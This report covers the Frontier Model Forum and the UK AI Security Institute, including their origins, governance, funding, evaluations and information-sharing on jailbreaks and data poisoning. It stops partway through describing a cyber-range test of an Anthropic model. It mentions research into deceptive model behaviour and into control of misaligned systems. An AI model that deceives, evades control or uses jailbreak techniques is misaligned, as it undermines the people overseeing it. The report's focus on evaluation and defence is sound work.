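# Industry and government bodies for building technical understanding of frontier AI

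## What these bodies are and the situation in 2023 that produced them

The Frontier Model Forum, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation say their task is to find out what the most capable AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Four AI companies founded the Forum in July 2023. The British and American governments announced their bodies that November, both originally named the AI Safety Institute. About a dozen governments have since set up similar bodies, and an international network links them.

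All of these bodies started from the same problem. Testing one of the most capable AI models requires the model itself, staff who know how to draw out its abilities, enough computing power to run it thousands of times, and some knowledge of how the developer built it. In 2023, a few companies held nearly all of this. According to a progress report reproduced in the essay *On the UK Summit*, Ian Hogarth, who chaired a British government taskforce on frontier AI, expected "a small handful of companies" to finish training markedly stronger models in the first half of 2024. Officials could try the products already on sale, but they could not independently examine the next models.

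A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time. Governments adopted similar wording in November 2023. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported at the Forum's launch that its founders used a narrower definition, in which frontier models "exceed" the most advanced existing ones. Read strictly, that definition excludes every model already on the market. Under either definition, a model stops being a frontier model as better ones appear.

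An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures that stop a released model from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. They write 200 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and virologists agree on the right answer to each. The model answers 130 correctly, a score of 65%. For comparison, the testers put the same questions to working biologists, who average 45%. This shows that the model beats the biologists on questions of this kind, but it doesn't prove that a beginner with the model could do the laboratory work. To check the safeguards, the testers put the questions to the version meant for the public and count the refusals. Then they reword the questions to get round the refusals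 (a "jailbreak") and count again.

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model by an outside body before the developer releases it. The developer must give that body access, and most developers have done so under a voluntary agreement, in which a developer provides access or information without being legally required to.

### What counts as an AI safety institute

The usual definition comes from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), which studied the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were safety-focused, governmental and technical.

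"Safety-focused" means that the institutes dealt with the risks of advanced models, such as helping with cyber-attacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and left the rest of AI policy to other departments. "Governmental" means that each institute was part of its country's government: the British one in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the American one in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Japanese one in an agency of the economy ministry. Araujo and colleagues think this probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since a company that refused could expect tougher rules later. "Technical" means that researchers formed the core of the staff. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, known for his work on AI safety.

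The definition is based on three very young organisations, and partly on what they planned to do. When Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024, only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Its tests covered cyber-attacks, expert-level chemistry and biology, models acting on their own over many steps, and resistance to jailbreaks.

None of the three had regulatory powers. An institute of the first-wave type can only request information from companies, while a regulator can demand it. In July 2023, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI and sent the company a 20-page demand for records on how it handled the risks of its models, IAPP reported. The European Union's AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the EU's AI Act, so Araujo and colleagues treat it as a separate case.

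A standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), writes specifications by consensus and leaves others to apply them. The bodies in this report are not clearly separate from standards organisations. NIST is itself a standards agency, and some critics say the institutes duplicate the work of existing standards bodies.

The Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) described the Frontier Model Forum as a trade organisation and possibly the first true AI lobby. A trade organisation answers to its members. The founders preferred "industry body", the term in OpenAI's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*. Under either label, the Forum belongs to companies, so it cannot be an AI safety institute, even though its founders also made evaluations part of its work.

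Private evaluators are the closest to the institutes in their daily work. METR and Apollo Research, two research organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, belong to a field that began growing quickly in late 2022 and early 2023, before any government had an institute. They lack a state's standing and its access to sensitive information. Araujo and colleagues think the field could not have kept up with the industry if it had consisted only of such groups.

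### Before 2023

The companies had already tried a joint body. On 28 September 2016, researchers from Amazon, DeepMind and its owner Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that would develop best practices and improve public understanding of AI (DeepMind, 2016). Each company took a seat on a ten-member board, Fortune (2016) reported, and the founders said they did not intend to lobby governments. Apple joined them, as did organisations from outside the industry. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, announced that it would join alongside Human Rights Watch and UNICEF and work on the Partnership's theme of "safety-critical AI".

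The Partnership had grown to 126 partner organisations in 2024, according to the article *Partnership on AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Its subjects ranged from fairness and privacy to the reliability of systems. Its founders promised research and recommendations, which is different from testing one company's unreleased model.

The closest government equivalent to an institute was NIST, the American agency for measurement and standards. It released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and handling the risks of AI systems, about six months before July 2023, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the privacy group EPIC. The framework was general, so later in 2023 the White House commissioned a companion to it for generative AI, which produces text and images.

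### From GPT-4 to Bletchley

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who numbered 27,565 by 5 May, called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They said laboratories and independent experts should use the pause to write shared safety protocols that would make systems following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", with independent outsiders auditing compliance. They also called for new regulatory authorities, a system of auditing and certification, and public money for technical safety research.

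In April the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced models. The taskforce later became the UK institute. In May President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released the second open letter of the spring, a single sentence signed by scientists and company leaders. It said that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. The letter included no request for testing or any other specific measure.

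Specific promises came on 21 July, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and three of the commitments bear on testing and shared knowledge:

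- The companies would carry out internal and external red-teaming, meaning tests in which people attack a system to find its flaws. They would give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools, self-replication and societal harms such as bias.
- They would share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. For this they would "establish or join a forum or mechanism" to develop common standards.
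- They would publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run.

The commitments had considerable limits. Those concerning particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released, which excluded GPT-4. Companies could engage any independent experts as external testers, and no government body had a role in the testing. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), AGORA's copy of the fact sheet, describes the testing as carried out only "in part" by independent experts. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, thought some of the listed practices were sound, including testing before release, but IAPP quoted his complaint that the commitments were "vague and voluntary". The White House called them a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them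 to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

Five days later, on 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. Its declared aims included technical evaluations and shared best practice.

The American government moved from seeking promises to setting requirements on 30 October, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The Department of Energy had the same time to plan its own tools for testing whether models could assist with nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

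He also gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing what the order called "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. Until officials chose a better criterion, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Owners also had to report computing clusters once they reached 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

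Companies had to report their red-teaming results to the government. But the reporting deadline fell six months before the deadline for NIST's guidelines. In the meantime, a company had to report the results of any relevant tests it had conducted, so one that had conducted none had no results to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, according to the notes to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. In a further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

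The last of these events was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, partly because nobody fully understood what such models could do. They said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety testing, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks themselves, develop expertise in the public sector and support an international research network. They also backed a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field.

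On the second day, a smaller group without China discussed testing by governments. Ten countries, the European Union and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI endorsed a statement published by the UK Government as *Safety Testing* (2023). They agreed that models needed rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure outside evaluations took place, and planned to share results with other countries where that was safe.

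In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) presented this as a break with the past. The British prime minister said that until then, only the companies developing new models had tested their safety. Rappler reported a blunter version, that companies should not "mark their own homework". Sunak exaggerated a little in saying that only the companies did this testing, because the non-profit evaluators were already at work, though they had no power to insist on access either.

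The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes what the companies conceded in two different ways. According to its opening lines, countries and developers "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. According to a later passage, the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and governments committed themselves "depending on their circumstances". The second wording is much weaker and closer to the signed-off statement. Neither document specified how much access testers would get, how long they would have, or what would happen if a model did badly.

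According to the UK Government's summary, several participants wanted to go further and put the voluntary commitments on a legal footing in due course. Others proposed that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, or that governments should begin testing during training. The participants left all of these proposals for later summits. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives taking part, praised the testing commitments but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

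Britain launched its institute at the summit, and Sunak mentioned the American one alongside it in his closing speech. The British institute's first milestone was to have a process ready for evaluating the models companies would deploy in 2024.

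## The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI compete for the same customers. They set up the Forum so that they could nevertheless work together on testing their models and warn one another of dangers. In the joint announcement that OpenAI and the other three published on 26 July 2023, they gave it four objectives:

- to advance safety research and make independent, standardised evaluations of models possible;
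- to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, and help the public understand the technology;
- to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies;
- to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety and were willing to support the Forum's joint projects. The founders promised to build a public library of technical evaluations, create secure channels for sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, and appoint an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds "over the coming months".

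### Which promises the founders kept

The Forum seems never to have set up its advisory board. The founders repeated their promise to create one on an early version of the Forum's website (Frontier Model Forum, *Our purpose*) and again in October 2023, when Reuters (2023) reported that the board was still some months away. The Forum's current description of its governance (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*) mentions only an executive director and an operating board of company representatives. Outsiders therefore lack the formal say in the Forum's strategy that the advisory board was meant to give them.

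The library of evaluations has not appeared either, at least in the form the founders described. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, contains papers, comments on government proposals and news, but no collection of tests. The closest equivalent is two biological test sets that outside researchers built with money from a fund the founders set up. The channel for exchanging information exists, but it took twenty months to arrange and does not include governments.

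The Forum no longer has its fourth objective. Its three mandates are best practices and standards, safety science, and information sharing. It concentrates on severe risks to public safety and security, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber-attacks. This task is narrower than the one the founders described, and probably more realistic for a small organisation.

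The Forum also replaced the founders' definition of a frontier model, which required a model to exceed all existing ones. For membership purposes, a frontier model is now a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. If the best model of a year ago scores 60 on a benchmark and today's best scores 80, a company whose model scores 65 still qualifies. The Forum says it chose the looser wording to let in more companies that could contribute.

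### Who runs it, who pays and who belongs

Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has directed the Forum since October 2023. He answers to the operating board, on which each member company has one seat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the six board members, none of whom has a title that suggests they run a research team. Four work in policy or external affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and the policy leads from Google DeepMind and Meta. The other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director from Amazon's cloud business.

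The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. It takes part in policymaking in other ways. By March 2026 it had answered five American government consultations, and in June Meserole testified before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he said he would not advocate specific policy measures, but then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including the Forum's own, instead of creating new ones. This may not be lobbying, but it is policy advice that suits the Forum. At the launch, Confino had quoted the view that policymakers, not organisations like the Forum, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

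Members fund the Forum through fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and it spent between 55% and 61% of its budget on programmes. If the six companies split the 2025 revenue equally, each paid about $500,000. By comparison, the British government started its taskforce with £100 million.

Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. No other company had followed by June 2026, when Meserole listed the members for Congress. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out what an applicant must show:

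- It has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. (The founders had required both.)
- It publicly acknowledges that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publishes its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them.
- It reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, in a process that may delay or suspend a release.
- It supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
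- It will take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

Several important developers, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not members of the Forum. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of how open the major developers are, included all three for the first time because they had become prominent enough. Mistral, which endorsed the statement on testing at Bletchley, is not a member either, so the Forum has no Chinese or European company. The index also found that openness across the industry had declined after improving the year before, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a company meets criteria like the Forum's.

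### Papers and shared practices

Most of the Forum's publicly visible work consists of publications. Between October 2023 and July 2026 it published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. Only one of these, a brief on the meaning of "red teaming", came out in its first nine months.

The technical reports cover what the Forum calls frontier AI frameworks, documents in which a company states which model abilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Four reports came out between April and August 2025. They cover assessing capabilities, setting thresholds, using outside assessors, and reducing risk through technical and procedural measures, the subject of the Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). A fifth report, published in February 2026, applied the approach to cyber risks.

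The biology briefs illustrate the problem this work addresses. Two companies might each announce that their new model is below their threshold for biological risk. One might mean that the model could not help an untrained person make a known pathogen, based on a written test. The other might mean that the model could not help a trained scientist make something new, based on watching people work in a laboratory. The announcements would sound alike but concern different dangers and rest on different evidence.

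Three briefs summarised in the Forum's annual report each deal with part of this. A December 2024 brief sorts biological evaluations by method and by the area of biology they test, so a reader could see at once that the two companies had measured different things. A May 2025 brief describes what the Forum calls an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold, the level of biological ability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. It also gives initial guidance on the evidence a company needs to decide whether a model has reached that level.

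Companies also have to decide how much to tell other people, since a detailed account of what a model can do in biology might help someone dangerous. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three tiers of reporting. Companies would publish some information, share some only within trusted networks of experts, and keep the rest to themselves.

These briefs give companies a common vocabulary and a rough common threshold. They do not by themselves make the companies' results comparable, because each company still chooses, runs and interprets its own tests. The wording is also cautious. A model at the threshold "may" need stronger safeguards, and the reporting tiers reflect only "preliminary thinking" among the members. A company could therefore follow all three briefs and still release a model that another member would have held back.

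In the second half of 2026, the Forum extended this work to failures of safeguards. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, published for comment until 21 December, sets out a common scale for rating the severity of these failures.

Common practices would matter more if a standards organisation adopted them. Meserole told Congress that the Forum contributes to standards work, and cited a draft American standard for managing risks particular to frontier AI.

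### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders also fund outside research. In October 2023 they and philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund, which has since grown to $12 million. The donors named in the Forum's annual report are Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the McGovern Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has financed much work on AI risk.

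The fund has awarded grants in two rounds. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients for biological evaluations and for ways to deal with dangerous capabilities and detect deceptive behaviour by models. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). The Forum puts the total at more than $10 million, but the two rounds add up to a little over $9.2 million, and the Forum does not itemise the difference.

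One of the two results the Forum singles out is the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs and microscope images. Experts validated the questions, and companies' safety teams, regulators and academics can obtain them. The test addresses one of the questions the Forum was founded to answer, whether a model can give practical help that a textbook doesn't.

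Nemesys Insights produced about 1,000 prompts, organised by the steps an attacker would have to take, for testing how far a model could assist with bacterial weapons. It had not released them by the end of 2025 because a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous was still under way.

At first the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund. In June 2025 it announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. This weakened the fund's independence, because companies whose models need testing now control, through the Forum's board, the organisation that distributes money for developing the tests. Nothing in the record suggests that the Forum has used this position to steer researchers away from awkward subjects, and the fund's subjects include biological weapons and deceptive models, which could reflect badly on the companies. But a separate administrator gave some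 protection against such steering, and the Forum has not announced a replacement. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research.

### The information-sharing agreement

Companies often learn things about their models that other companies would want to know. A trick that defeats the safeguards of one chatbot may well defeat those of its rivals. In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement for passing on such discoveries. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers the following:

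- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or proper working. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material from which a model learns.
- **Threats** are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might report who is likely to be behind an attack and how the attack works.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as assistance with biological weapons, offensive cyber-attacks or a model acting autonomously.

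If a researcher at one member company finds a new jailbreak and the company decides to share it, researchers at the other members can try it on their own models and fix any weaknesses it exposes. The Forum had done something similar before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on hostile uses of its models, the Forum arranged for their counterparts at other companies to hear about the findings.

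Nobody outside the six companies receives the information shared under the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, describes the exchange as confidential and says it protects the members' intellectual property. The text of the agreement is also secret, so outsiders don't know, for example, how quickly a member is supposed to pass on a serious discovery.

Governments have to learn of such things in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how a developer might choose to brief an agency on a new capability or early red-teaming results, informally and on terms that suit both sides. It distinguishes these briefings from incident reporting. Slides under the same title on NIST's website explain that incident reporting takes place after something has gone wrong,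 within a fixed period, and usually runs in one direction, from companies to an authority. The members' agreement is not a reporting system of that kind.

#### Competition law

Competition (antitrust) law forbids agreements between rivals that restrain trade. Even exchanging information can be illegal if it helps companies coordinate prices or output. The Forum and its members' lawyers therefore spent about a year defining what members could share and arranging legal protections. They limited the agreement to risks to national security and public safety, so it covers jailbreaks but not price lists or launch dates.

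Information about capabilities of concern is harder to classify because it could be both valuable for safety and commercially sensitive. If a company warns its rivals that an unreleased model can break into computer networks by itself, it also tells them how far its research has got. They might speed up or delay their own releases in response.

Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted to know when information companies volunteer to an agency might become public. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, however, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a special antitrust waiver suggests, although the routes differ in how much protection they offer.

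The risk of being sued is real in any case. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI) of illegally coordinating to slow down AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit concerns an alleged pact on the pace of development, not the Forum's agreement, but a cautious company lawyer might still conclude that talking to competitors about safety is legally risky.

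#### What members have used it for

The Forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said they had also used the agreement to write guidance and compile test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The update gives no figures and describes no specific cases, so readers cannot tell how often the companies exchange warnings.

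Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which is often much cheaper than building a model from scratch. Developers routinely distill their own models, but the practice becomes adversarial when a competitor does it on a large scale against the owner's terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, Hindustan Times' reprint of the report. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

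The safety argument for this cooperation, which Meserole made to Congress, is that a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy once its makers release it openly. The companies also have money at stake. Bloomberg's sources said American officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars in lost profit each year. Meserole also said legal guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, which is understandable when several large companies are cooperating against cheaper competitors.

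The case shows that the channel works when every member stands to gain from it. It is weaker evidence that a company would use the channel to disclose something embarrassing or commercially damaging about its own model, and there is no public example of a member doing so.

### Criticism and the Forum's answers

With six members, the Forum can improve practice only in part of the industry. Developers with no published safety guidelines cannot join, so its entry requirements may exclude the companies where improvement would do the most good. The Forum has responded by loosening its definition of a frontier model and, in February 2026, announcing a plan to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. By the end of July, its list of news and publications contained no report of a trial.

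The Forum has no visible means of disciplining its members. Its membership criteria describe what a company must show to join, but mention no penalty for one that later abandons its safety reviews. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained that, because the full information-sharing agreement was unpublished, it was impossible to tell how anyone would enforce it, "if at all". The same writer was still glad that such bodies exist, because company lawyers and press officers might let researchers share sensitive safety findings privately with other laboratories even if they wouldn't let them publish.

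The Forum presents its arrangements as voluntary and has never claimed to be a regulator. Meserole defends this approach by arguing that building on relationships of trust is faster and more effective than creating institutions from nothing. His argument is reasonable for warnings, because a company that expected punishment would have a reason to keep quiet about its failures. It is less convincing for safety practices, because a company racing its rivals may be tempted to shorten its tests, and a shared brief that it is free to ignore will do little to stop it.

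On a small budget, the Forum has produced 23 papers, two rounds of grants and a working channel, which it can cite against the criticism that it has little to show. It also says that some of its work is too sensitive to publish. This is plausible given the subjects, but it means outsiders can't judge what may be the most important part of the work.

Meserole's testimony suggests that the Forum had limited success in informing policymakers. He said he had joined because the public and policymakers would need credible channels for learning what frontier models could do. He argued that the latest models' skill at finding software flaws should have surprised nobody. In the summer of 2024, an AI system found and repaired a flaw in a widely used database. A year later, researchers at Berkeley found 15 previously unknown flaws using the models then available, and Google soon reported about 20 more.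 Yet he said policymakers' awareness of this trend had been "relatively low", nearly three years after the Forum was founded with informing them as one of its objectives, though it was never the only body responsible for doing so.

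## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The British institute employs its own researchers and tests the companies' models itself, work that the Forum leaves to its members. It is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates these models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Since April 2023 it has had four names, and in July 2026 it moved to a new department. It has never had the legal power to make a company hand over a model.

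### Four names

In April 2023, the government announced the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers wanted Britain to develop its own large general-purpose models and use them in public services, and they also wanted the technology to be safe.

By 12 September, the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, the name used in *Large language models* (2023), the transcript of its chair Ian Hogarth's evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Its work had also narrowed. In a hearing published by the UK Parliament, a questioner remarked on "a shift more to safety and risk" and asked Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, whether the government wanted Britain to be a hub for safety or to seize the opportunities. Camrose rejected the choice, saying that people would only adopt AI that deserved their trust, so safety had to come first.

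The third name, AI Safety Institute, arrived with the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and made the body permanent. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it three functions:

- to develop and carry out evaluations of advanced AI systems;
- to drive basic research on AI safety;
- to help policymakers, companies, academics, other countries and the public exchange information.

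The rest of the science department remained responsible for helping Britain build and use AI. The government said the institute's purpose was to minimise surprise from rapid and unexpected advances. It also said that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation, and that its evaluations would not designate any system as safe. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, for example if it helps a tester plan a cyber-attack, but a failed attempt does not show that the model is safe, because a better tester might succeed later.

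Members of Parliament have since asked whether the institute should get more power. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government in July 2025 that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. The medicines regulator, for example, would regulate an AI system that reads X-rays. It is then unclear who would regulate a general-purpose model before it has a particular use, which is the stage at which the institute works. When a member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions that October, Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's job as research into the most serious emerging risks.

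### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's fourth name in Munich on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, he told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) that the team had always focused on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the new name reflected this better. He said the work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which his department dealt with elsewhere.

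He also announced that a new criminal misuse team would study crime with the Home Office, and that the institute would work more closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security. The institute would test models from any country, whether their developers kept them closed or published them for anyone to download.

Critics regretted the topics Kyle had excluded. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, worried that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. The AI Security Institute is still expected to examine whether a model helps criminals write ransomware, but not whether a model that employers use to rank job applications marks women down. Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government scheme that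 supports remedies for bias, but the scheme does not test frontier models before their release.

Kyle's claim of continuity is only partly right. When the government launched the institute in 2023, it promised to explore risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. But Kyle's description does fit the evaluations the institute had published by October 2024.

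The institute's work is also broader than its new name suggests. Kyle warned that risks might come from the models as well as from people misusing them. The AI Security Institute still lists alignment (whether systems behave as intended), human control of misaligned systems, and autonomy among its research areas. It also kept some social questions, including how AI could influence people's views, and published a study of persuasion in *Science*. When it was renamed, the institute dropped bias and free speech but kept loss of control, the concern of many people who had wanted a safety institute.

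Another criticism concerns the institute's ties to AI companies. At Bletchley, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology firms, had warned against entrenching a handful of private actors. That worry gained fresh grounds on the day the AI Security Institute took its new name, when the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. The agreement made the state a possible customer of a company whose models the institute tests. Kyle described the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier developers. This is true, since the institute depends on voluntary access, but critics of close relations would point to the same partnerships.

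### A start-up inside government

The institute says it was designed "like a startup in the government". In practice this means a small organisation that hires specialists from industry, gives them large computers and has direct support from the prime minister's office. In mid-2026 it reported the following resources:

- £66 million a year in funding;
- more than 100 technical staff;
- priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion;
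- more than £15 million to give to outside researchers.

The Greek news site Reporter.gr reports in *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* that the government set aside £240 million for the institute in 2025. At £66 million a year, this would last about three and a half years.

Pay is the hardest part of the model, because ordinary civil service salaries cannot attract people who could work for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The institute therefore adds a special allowance for technical staff. Its job advertisements have offered senior researchers up to about £145,000, roughly half of it from the allowance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that this is still less than the private sector pays, but think the institute has been effective at bringing top technical people into government. The backgrounds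 of its senior staff support this view. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Hogarth, a technology investor, was still the chair in mid-2026, three years after he took over the taskforce.

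Testers need computing power because they usually run a model more than once. A difficult cyber test can involve ten attempts of many hours each. Researchers who study how models work also need computing power, because they have to run and modify models on their own machines.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute since its foundation. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the institute among the functions that moved to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector. The Cabinet Office is therefore now responsible for both testing AI and promoting its use in government. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been the institute's interim director, and by September Henry de Zoete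 held the post.

The institute is a start-up inside government, but it still has to answer to Parliament and has been slow to do so. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and received no confirmation for almost two months. The institute had then suggested a date in the parliamentary recess, when members could not attend.

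### One evaluation from access to publication

In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The test shows how an evaluation works and how much can be concluded from its results.

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April but gave it only to selected organisations. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of a handful of bodies with access to the model before its release.

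The institute already had a suitable test, a cyber range called "The Last Ones". A cyber range is a network of virtual computers built for practising attacks, and this one imitates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Many steps depend on earlier ones. For example, a password found on one machine opens another. The institute estimated that a human professional would need about 20 hours. Short puzzles can show whether a model knows how to exploit a particular flaw, but a range also tests whether the model can keep to a plan, notice when something fails and try another route.

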